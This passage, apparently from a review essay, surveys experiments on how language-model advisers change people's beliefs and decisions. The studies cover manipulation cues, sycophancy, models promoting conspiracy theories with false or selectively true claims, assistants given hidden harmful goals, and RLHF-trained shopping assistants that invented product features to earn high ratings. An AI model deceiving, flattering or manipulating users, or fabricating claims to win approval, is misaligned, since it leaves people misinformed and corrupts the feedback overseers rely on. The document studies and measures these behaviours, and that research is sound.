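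The public policy results fit a small effect of cues better than no effect. The goal-plus-cues group had the higher percentage on all twelve outcomes, although the difference for donations was only 14.7% against 14.6%. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the same people contributed to several outcomes.

A cue could even have a fairly large effect on the people who encountered one. If each public policy conversation had five replies and cues fell at random, about 84% of the goal-plus-cues conversations would contain at least one cue, compared with 37% of the goal-only ones. The instructions would then have exposed only an extra 47 people in every 100 to a cue.

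The gap in flipped beliefs was about 3.4 percentage points. If cues explain all of it, encountering at least one cue raised the chance of a flip by

3.4 / 0.47 ≈ 7 percentage points.

The margin of error is wide, however. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from -6 to 20, so cues might backfire slightly or might lead one extra person in five to change their mind. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a gap of 3.4 points would take about 3,400 people per group, and this comparison had just over 500. The prompts also differed in more than cues, since only the goal-only prompt included an instruction not to deceive.

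Results can also differ between outcome measures. Participants in India were less likely than those in the UK and US to strengthen their beliefs about public policy or health, but more likely to commit money. A cue count that predicted belief change well in one country could therefore predict spending there poorly.

### Some cues went with more persuasion and others with less

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues in a conversation correlated with its outcome. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned others or cast doubt on the person's environment. No cue correlated significantly with either behavioural outcome.

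The DeepMind measures count only movement towards the model's goal, so they are a fairer test of a detector than Shen and colleagues' measure, but the results are still mixed.

A significant correlation here could still be weak. With 1,000 to 1,350 people for each belief outcome, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant but would explain less than half a percent of the variation. The researchers corrected for multiple tests when comparing the groups, but not when testing these correlations. Testing five cues against four outcomes, for example, would produce an average of one significant correlation out of 20 by chance. The latest version of the paper corrects a data-filtering error that affected this analysis, so accounts based on earlier versions may give different results.

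There are at least three possible reasons why appeals to fear and guilt went with less persuasion.

People may notice these appeals and resent them. *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of Shen and colleagues' experiment from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that users may reject tactics they recognise but be influenced by a gentle, personalised nudge they don't notice. If so, removing the appeals would make the model more persuasive.

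The appeals may also leave less room for facts. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size.

Or the model may appeal to fear and guilt only when someone disagrees with it, like the assistant that invented a deadline only for borrowers who refused. The appeals would then be a sign that someone was hard to persuade, and they might even have worked.

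There is some evidence that cue rates depend on who the model is talking to. When the researchers had another language model play the participant, the judge flagged 64.5% of replies under the goal-plus-cues prompt and 22.3% under the goal-only prompt, both more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated and real participants interact differently. They gave the simulated participants either high or low resistance, so comparing cue rates between the two groups would be a simple test of whether resistance provokes cues. In the real conversations, one could check whether people had objected before the first cue appeared.

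The positive correlations are ambiguous too. One of the flip cards against taxing private school fees gives the argument that revenue forecasts often leave out the pupils who would move to state schools. If a reply made the same point, a judge could reasonably flag it as casting doubt on official information. But if the point is correct, it is a good reason to become less confident in the policy. Some of the link between this cue and belief change may therefore come from ordinary persuasion.

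A cue count also leaves out how strong a cue is and when it appears. A passing remark about families who would lose out counts the same as a long accusation of selfishness. Rating the intensity of each cue would help with this. A conversation gets the same label whether the cue was in the first reply or the last, when the person may have already decided. Asking for the person's opinion after every reply would help with timing, though people who keep stating an opinion might become more attached to it.

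### Following the model was not necessarily a mistake

For most of the choices in the study, we cannot tell whether following the model left people worse off.

The policy questions have no agreed answer, and which supplement is better depends on the person. For example, one sleep tablet works within 20 minutes for 90% of users but leaves 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other is slower and has few side effects. Moving towards the faster tablet would be a mistake for someone who drives to work at six, but might be sensible for someone who can sleep in.

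The funds look easier to judge because participants had to maximise profit over five years. The description of the stable fund in the UK and US versions says it might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one. The risky fund might gain 25% or lose 25%. If p is the chance of a good year, the expected annual returns, in per cent, are

- stable fund: 8p - 2(1 - p) = 10p - 2
- risky fund: 25p - 25(1 - p) = 50p - 25.

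The two funds have equal expected returns when p, the probability of a good year, is 0.575. The risky fund has the higher expected return above that value, and the stable fund does below it. Participants did not know p. The model did not always promote the same fund, so it must have pushed some people toward the better one, whichever that was.

The money outcomes are a poorer measure of harm than they seem. As the paper describes them, the finance and health measures count people who spent their bonus on the strategy or supplement they had chosen, whichever it was. Someone who ignored Gemini's case for the risky fund and invested the extra dollar in the stable one would count as having made a commitment.

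In the finance task, investing the extra dollar could be the better decision. The dollar would double if the person's strategy grew by more than 5%, halve if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. On the figures participants had seen, someone who had put everything into the stable fund would double the dollar in a typical good year and keep it in a typical bad year. If talking to Gemini persuaded that person to invest, the decision would still count towards the study's proxy for outcome harm.

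Researchers could ask participants to choose between two funds with identical holdings but different fees, so that one choice is wrong, and have the model argue for the fund with the higher fees.

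## Experiments that check beliefs against the truth

When a question has a right answer, researchers can tell whether a conversation left someone better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, quizzed 888 people on ten such questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Of these people, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a fellow participant who earned money by persuading them, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

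For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

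Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. An average over all the questions would have hidden both effects, because people who talked to Claude got about 69% right overall, compared with 70% for those who worked alone. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced some of the questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75% right, compared with 84% with truthful persuasion and 58% with deceptive persuasion.

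### Is the truth easier to argue for?

People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This makes the truth look much easier to sell. But people working alone were right 70% of the time, so a persuader whom everyone ignored would still have "persuaded" 70% of them of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. (On a question with two options, following a truthful persuader and answering correctly should be the same thing, so it is unclear why one figure is 88.6% and the other 82.4%.)

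Truthful arguments still had some advantage, relative to how much each kind could change accuracy. Without help, people got 30% of the questions wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments reduced that by about 12 percentage points. Its deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15 points, when they could have lowered it by as much as 70.

The advantage may depend on what people already know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, chose hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Students who answered them without help were right only 47% of the time. AI advisers did better when arguing for the correct answer only if people were already very confident of their own answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting a fluent argument for a wrong one.

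Liu and colleagues' participants became more sceptical of Claude during the quiz. The share who gave Claude's answer when it was wrong fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but the share did not clearly fall when Claude was right. People who stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. However, participants had to know some of the answers to notice that Claude was wrong.

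Jones and colleagues tested whether people need this kind of check. Some participants had an adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded people 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they didn't reveal it, the accurate adviser persuaded people 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the bad adviser. The borrower who asks about mortgages is like the participants who never saw the answers, because she may wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

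### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

People had little attachment to their quiz answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that people already had. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory.

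An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so moving towards a theory almost always meant moving away from the truth. This makes belief shift a good guide to belief accuracy here. If someone's belief in a false theory rises from 55 to 69, their Brier score worsens from 0.30 to 0.48.

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The false claims in the table are those that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

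| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after arguments for | Fall in belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

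Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Very large changes were more common with debunking, which moved 16% of people by at least 40 points in the first experiment, compared with 7% for promotion. People did not seem to notice which model was misleading them. They rated the model promoting the theory as more informative than the one debunking it, and about as unbiased.

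The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, partly because in about 15% of conversations GPT-4o did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, the effect was still 64% of the standard model's. The groups were recruited separately, so their participants may have differed in other ways. However, debunking worked about equally well in all three groups, which makes a large difference between them less likely.

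GPT-4o could also mislead people with mostly true statements, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the accuracy instruction. Each statement can pass a fact-check while the selection supports a false conclusion, as with the true reports of plane crashes in Carroll and colleagues' example.

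A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and newer models, supports the same conclusion. When told to promote a theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. The figures were 82% and 21 points for xAI's Grok 4, and 89% and 16 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Of these three, the model that made false claims least often raised belief at least as much as the others. Belief fell by 14 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory.

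After the promoting conversations, participants had a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people about 6 points more sceptical than they were at the start. Research ethics required an immediate correction, so we can't tell how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. Liu and colleagues do, however, cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which debunking dialogues with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

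### More persuasive models made more false claims

Researchers can check the claims people hear in support of a political opinion, even though they usually can't score the opinion itself as true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

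The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, people's opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Some more psychological strategies, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than that basic instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the link between the number of checkable claims and persuasion holds for human persuaders too.

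As the number of claims went up, their accuracy tended to go down. With the information instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

In the average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, it made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims.

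The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were also not more persuasive. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no clear change in persuasion.

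After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained. The researchers measured support for policies, so we don't know how many of the false claims people believed at the time or still believed a month later. A short quiz about specific claims from each conversation would have answered that, and could have shown harm to belief accuracy even where the change of opinion was reasonable.

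### Agreement that hides the truth

An adviser can also leave people misinformed by agreeing with what they already think. Researchers call this sycophancy, which includes flattering users and favouring whatever supports their views.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They told a chatbot their guess, received another sequence that fitted the rule, and guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot replies with 8-10-12, that guess seems confirmed.

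Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the chatbot picked its examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 sequences fit the true rule and only 10 of them also fit the narrow one. The person gives each rule a 50% chance and assumes the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit whichever rule is correct. A sequence like 8-10-12 then has a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 40 under the true one, so it is four times as likely under the narrow rule. Her confidence in the narrow rule rises to

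0.5 × (1/10) / [0.5 × (1/10) + 0.5 × (1/40)] = 80%.

A second such example raises her confidence in her guess to 94%. If the chatbot had picked at random, three-quarters of its examples would have contradicted her guess, and one contradicting example would have been enough to rule it out.

In the experiment, 557 people used one of five versions of GPT-5.1. One version showed random sequences of even numbers, and 29.5% of its users found the rule. The rate was 8.4% for a version told to confirm people's guesses and 5.9% for ordinary GPT-5.1. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirmation group and 5.4 points in the ordinary GPT-5.1 group, but fell by 56.8 points in the random group. The confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery rates because 16% of the random group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the confirmation group.

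Another version was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to show. Among its users, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1. This suggests that the choice of evidence did more harm than the praise, although the praising model could also choose confirming evidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) separates the two more cleanly by comparing chatbots that agreed with users at different rates but were similar in tone and ability. It reports that the more agreeable chatbot misled novices who were trying to fix machine-learning models.

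Sycophantic advice may still be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks from economics and related fields, including stock-market forecasts and probability problems. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

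The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer. It also moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and the more sycophantic version did so less. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias, which most of the 249 experts they surveyed had not expected.

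Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, whereas Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic adviser with an unbiased source of examples. A borrower who leans towards a fixed rate could learn a lot from an agreeable assistant that explains early repayment charges, but still learn less than she would from one that also explained the case against a fixed rate.

A model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its effect on users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four versions of a chatbot under conversational pressure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The version instructed to be objective got 81.9% right, and the most sycophantic one got 8.7%. Yet when people discussed contested policies with these versions, how often they changed their minds did not clearly differ between them. People also rated the objective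 version lower for respect and satisfaction, so a developer relying on ratings would have had reason to prefer the others. Because the policies had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whose beliefs became more accurate.

### Honest advice that was wrong

Advice can also leave people with worse answers when it is wrong but not meant to mislead. Khanna and colleagues had medical students each diagnose 15 real cases with advice from GPT-4, which was correct 73.4% of the time. The students were randomly assigned to see either GPT-4's diagnosis alone or the diagnosis with an explanation. The explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

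The paper gives the net effect as a gain of 3.2 points, but this counts only the gains. Including the losses, it is

0.734 × 4.3 - 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points.

Explanations helped overall because the AI was usually right. If they had the same effects with a less accurate AI, they would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 52% of the time. Students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand showed much larger effects, gaining 13.8 points when the AI was right and losing 14.4 when it was wrong.

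An explanation for a wrong answer gives people a reason to believe it, and they may never hear the reasons against it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a remedy by showing some participants a language model's arguments for both possible answers. When the model's own answer was wrong, these participants were more accurate than those who saw no arguments. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated, but a similar display might have helped the medical students.

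Unlike the AI in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, which had a decent record, the advisers in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) were mostly wrong. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could then switch to it.

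The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The advisers offered no argument and applied no pressure. Someone who always followed the worst adviser would be right 20% of the time, compared with one time in three by guessing at random.

When participants didn't know how accurate the worst adviser was, switching to its guesses made them less accurate than they had been alone. When they did know, they relied on it less and their accuracy no longer fell. With the best adviser, people improved whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied on the weaker advisers because they expected AI to be better at the task than these advisers were. The worst adviser's transcripts were also hard for people, whose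 own first guesses on them were worse than chance. Comparing groups with different advisers is therefore misleading, but the same people's answers before and after the advice can still be compared.

The wrong diagnoses and bad guesses would not meet the criteria of an LLM judge that checks for guilt-tripping, flattery or false urgency. If a follow-up study used conversations with these errors as its harmless comparison group, it would underestimate the harm of manipulative conversations.

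### Does accuracy depend on content or tactics?

In most of these experiments, people moved towards whatever the adviser argued for, and their accuracy rose or fell depending on whether that conclusion was true. Accurate information could still lead people to a false conclusion. GPT-4o could promote a conspiracy theory with mostly true claims, and Batista and Griffiths' chatbots misled people with sequences that all fitted the rule.

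The result does not show that tactics are unimportant. As in the invented table of good and bad mortgage advice, pressure can help people when the advice is good and harm them when it is bad. Suppose a pushy adviser gets 10 more people in every 100 to choose the answer it recommends than a calm one does. When the adviser is right in a share r of cases, pressure changes the number of correct answers per 100 people by

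10r - 10(1 - r) = 10(2r - 1).

If pressure from an adviser changed 10 answers in every 100, an adviser that is right 90% of the time would add 8 correct answers, and one that is right 20% of the time would remove 6. Pressure from an adviser that is right 50% of the time would have no effect on average accuracy. The explanations in Khanna and colleagues' study worked much like this last case, with nearly equal gains and losses.

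Some evidence suggests that an AI's style affects how readily people follow it. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than human persuaders did, and that people complied more with persuaders who used them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Both results are correlations, so they don't show that certainty or flattery caused the persuasion. Either could have moved people towards right answers as well as wrong ones.

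None of these experiments varied the truth of the advice and the use of manipulative tactics independently and then measured belief accuracy. Several of them did part of it:

- Liu and colleagues randomised whether Claude argued for the truth, but not which tactics it used.
- Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the persuasive strategy and gave one model instructions to fabricate, but they measured political opinions.
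- Khanna and colleagues compared explained and unexplained advice in both correct and incorrect cases, but an explanation is not a manipulative tactic.

Another experiment varied conversational style while keeping the false content the same. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the study, which researchers from the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. In the study, 477 American adults had a scripted conversation with a health assistant called Aida, whose answers included false claims. Aida made small talk, remembered earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter for some participants, and did none of this for others.

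The chatty version seemed less cold and mechanical, and people who saw it that way trusted its answers more, although they did not think it more accurate. Checking the claims made people trust them less, but only 61 of the 122 people who were free to check did so. The reported outcomes are trust and credibility, so they don't show how many people ended up believing the false advice. The experiment had no version of Aida that gave true advice, so it also can't show whether chattiness would make people better informed when the assistant is right. It tested small talk, which is very different from manipulative tactics such as guilt or false urgency.

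How well a manipulation label predicts inaccurate beliefs also depends on whether it covers lies. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include deliberate deception, so every conversation in which Claude argued for a wrong quiz answer could get the label. The label would then predict lower accuracy, mainly because it would identify the conversations in which Claude argued for wrong answers. A judge that counted only guilt, flattery and urgency might flag Claude's truthful and deceptive conversations equally often, and its flags would then predict accuracy poorly.

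Liu and colleagues' quiz would become a factorial experiment, like the one proposed earlier for mortgages, if it also randomized whether the model used manipulative tactics or calm argument on each question.

Detecting a change in accuracy from 70% to 74% takes about 2,000 answers in each of the four combinations, by the sample-size formula given earlier. That requires 800 people answering ten questions each, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are not fully independent. The results could also show whether tactics do more than get people to follow advice. If tactics make people think less carefully, accuracy might fall even when the model is right.

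## Studies that return to people later or tell them how they were influenced

The borrower can't resent the invented deadline until she learns it was invented, and she may not know for months whether the fixed rate suits her. Most of the experiments described so far ended too early to observe either. But in a few studies, researchers told participants about the adviser's tactics or factual errors, or questioned them again days or weeks later.

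### Exposing the tactics during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether people are swayed less when an interface points out manipulative tactics as they chat. The researchers gave 488 American adults an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with a harmful hidden goal and 17 tactics to choose from. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The researchers adapted the assistant from a harmful version in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

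Everyone sent this assistant seven to ten messages, and 238 people, chosen at random, also had the DISARM interface. After the assistant's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be influencing them and which hidden goal it might serve.

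Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal without the annotations and 3.3 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

People's confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups. The choice of topics may explain some of this rise, so it isn't clear evidence that the annotations protected people without making them less sure of themselves. The software offered each person the topics on which they had given the lowest belief and confidence ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to be higher the second time, even if nothing has changed. The same effect could account for some or all of the 3.3 points, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, because it applied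 to both.

The tags were accurate because the assistant had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took the tags from that choice. The researchers also had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. An interface for ordinary chatbots, without access to their plans, would therefore put many tags in the wrong place.

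### Reflection or a second influence?

The annotations may have made people think harder about the assistant's arguments, or may just have prompted them to distrust the assistant. The interface is itself fairly persuasive, because it names a harmful goal, displays an overall "influence level" and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist and rated the statement accordingly.

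The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from people who saw the annotations. People argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of messages, challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than 5%, and showed no resistance in about 40%. This pattern looks more like reflection than blanket rejection. However, the researchers did not classify messages from the group without annotations, so we don't know whether the annotations made people argue more. People who more often showed no resistance tended to move further towards the goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because stubborn people both argue more and move less.

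Adding false tags to honest messages would help separate the two explanations. Suppose an honest assistant moves people 12 points towards a well-supported conclusion without tags. If people still moved 11 points with the false tags, they would probably be checking the tags against the text. If they moved only 2 points, the tags would be making them distrust whatever the assistant said, leaving them less well informed.

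An accurate tag can also lead to a worse choice. A tag reading "false urgency" gives the borrower a good reason to ignore the deadline, but no reason to prefer the variable rate. If the tag makes her suspicious enough to reject the fixed rate, she could end up with the wrong loan. The heart patient might have refused his medicine if someone had pointed out that the nurse was flirting to get her way. To find out whether an interface improves decisions, researchers would have to annotate manipulative assistants that give good advice as well as those that give bad advice. The DISARM experiment used only harmful goals, and many of its topics, such as whether to value productivity over rest, have no agreed answer, so the smaller belief shift doesn't show that people's beliefs were more accurate.

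There is limited evidence that the annotations made people distrust AI in general. By the end of the study, both groups thought AI assistants were less competent and less honest than they had at the start. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the annotations, and by 0.06 points among those who didn't. The declines on three other measures of trust in AI did not clearly differ between the groups.

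After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal and asked again whether they planned to act on at least some of the advice.

| Plan to act on the advice (1 to 7) | Before learning the hidden goal | After learning it |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 4.24 | 3.63 |
| Annotations during the chat | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who learned about the manipulation only at the end were still more willing to act on the advice than the annotated group had been before the researchers confirmed the goal. They may have already made up their minds, or some of the advice may have been sensible and reasonable to keep. The researchers did not repeat the belief question at this point, so we can't tell how much of the 15-point shift would have reversed.

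### Satisfaction before and after learning the facts

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce replies that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising people's expectations, realistic or not.

The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Meta's Llama 3, using a larger language model to play the shopper. One version learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after the shopper had seen part of how the purchase turned out.

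Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to each version. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products' features. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

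They also calculated each person's "true utility". This was -1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
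| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after deciding, the two groups were almost equally satisfied, although one had made much worse purchases. A developer who collected only these first ratings would not have noticed the problem. Among people who used the version trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how good their purchases were.

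Outcome bias is probably not the main reason satisfaction fell, because whether the television had 8K resolution was already settled when the person bought it. Learning the true resolution afterwards is more like learning that the lender never set a deadline than learning that interest rates have since fallen.

All of this took place within one session, so the hindsight came only minutes after the purchase. Returning a product is also closer to changing one's mind on reflection than to feeling regret as the Decision Regret Scale measures it. Sending back an imaginary television takes much less effort than switching a mortgage, so the 64% figure is weak evidence of how many people would undo a real decision.

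Nobody labelled the individual conversations as manipulative. Liang and colleagues say that training on immediate feedback often led models to invent or exaggerate good features. In one example, a model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. It is debatable whether this was deliberate deception, because nobody told the model to mislead people and it may have learned only that such claims earned good ratings. A researcher could avoid that question by checking the chatbot's answers against the product descriptions and labelling the false ones. This would take little work, because the answers were written in advance, and it would show how well false claims predicted returns.

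### Regret doesn't identify the bad adviser

People can regret ignoring good advice as well as following bad advice. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska at Kozminski University in Warsaw asked 212 people to imagine losing out when buying airline tickets, a winter jacket or shares. In each story, an AI algorithm or a human expert offered advice. In half of the story versions, the reader followed advice that turned out to be wrong, and in the other half, the reader rejected advice that turned out to be right.

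Regret averaged about 4 out of 5. Overall, it did not clearly depend on whether the adviser was human or on whether the reader had followed the advice. Readers were much more willing to take the same adviser's advice again when the earlier advice had been right (an average of 3.75 out of 5) than when it had been wrong (1.95).

If real decisions follow the same pattern, a survey that asked only about regret would barely distinguish borrowers who ignored good advice from those who followed bad advice. Asking whether they would use the assistant again might separate the two groups. Their answers would still be an imperfect measure of the assistant's honesty, because people might also abandon an honest adviser whose forecast turned out wrong by chance.

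The lack of a difference in regret is weak evidence, partly because the researchers measured regret with two questions whose answers were poorly related (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.26 and 0.51, compared with at least 0.81 for the Decision Regret Scale). Such a noisy measure can easily miss a real difference. Because followed advice was always wrong and rejected advice always right, the effect of following advice and the effect of the advice being wrong could also have cancelled out. The participants lost no money, and none of the imaginary advisers used manipulative tactics.

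### Better-informed patients and regret

Research on patient decision aids provides a much larger test of whether regret reflects how well people decide. These aids, such as leaflets and websites, explain the options for a treatment or test and help patients work out what matters to them. If people regret decisions mainly because they were badly informed, the aids should reduce regret.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of decision aids in 2024. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about an educational game for prenatal screening, summarises the results. The review combined 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. Decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately. The reviewers found no evidence that the aids increased regret, but this does not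 show that better-informed patients regretted their decisions less.

A smaller review, *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, combined three trials involving breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Regret was 1.55 points lower with a decision aid on the 100-point Decision Regret Scale, but the confidence interval runs from 6 points lower to 2.9 points higher. The aids may therefore have reduced regret slightly or not at all.

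It would take a large study to detect an effect this small. For a difference d between two averages, when individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85 × 2s² / d².

Detecting a difference of 1.55 points takes about 2,100 people per group, assuming a standard deviation of 18. A study of manipulated users might need a similarly large sample, even if every label were correct.

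Information may have little effect on patients' regret because most report little regret anyway and later symptoms also affect it. A badly informed patient may also never find out what she wasn't told. So even if people regretted flagged conversations no more than unflagged ones, the flagged conversations could still have done harm.

How much regret people report also depends on which decision they are asked about. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, 84% of respondents reported some regret, compared with a median of 37% in an earlier review of studies from many areas of medicine. The survey asked about the most difficult decision people had faced rather than the most recent, which may have raised the figure. A follow-up survey of chatbot users should therefore name the decision they discussed, since people asked to pick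 their own example might choose the one that went worst.

The same survey linked regret to nine features of how people had made the decision, four personal characteristics and two consequences of the chosen option.

### Two to three weeks after asking for advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests instead. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

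Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that people readily say they have followed a chatbot's suggestions even when little is at stake. But 62% of the people who rated their problem as very serious also reported following the advice.

Following the advice did not leave people measurably better or worse off than talking about hobbies. Well-being was temporarily lower after the advice conversations, but by the second survey it did not differ from the control group's. The advice may still have helped some people and harmed others, and a decision to leave a job could take much longer than three weeks to turn out well or badly. Well-being is also a broad measure, so a person might regret one decision and still feel much the same about life.

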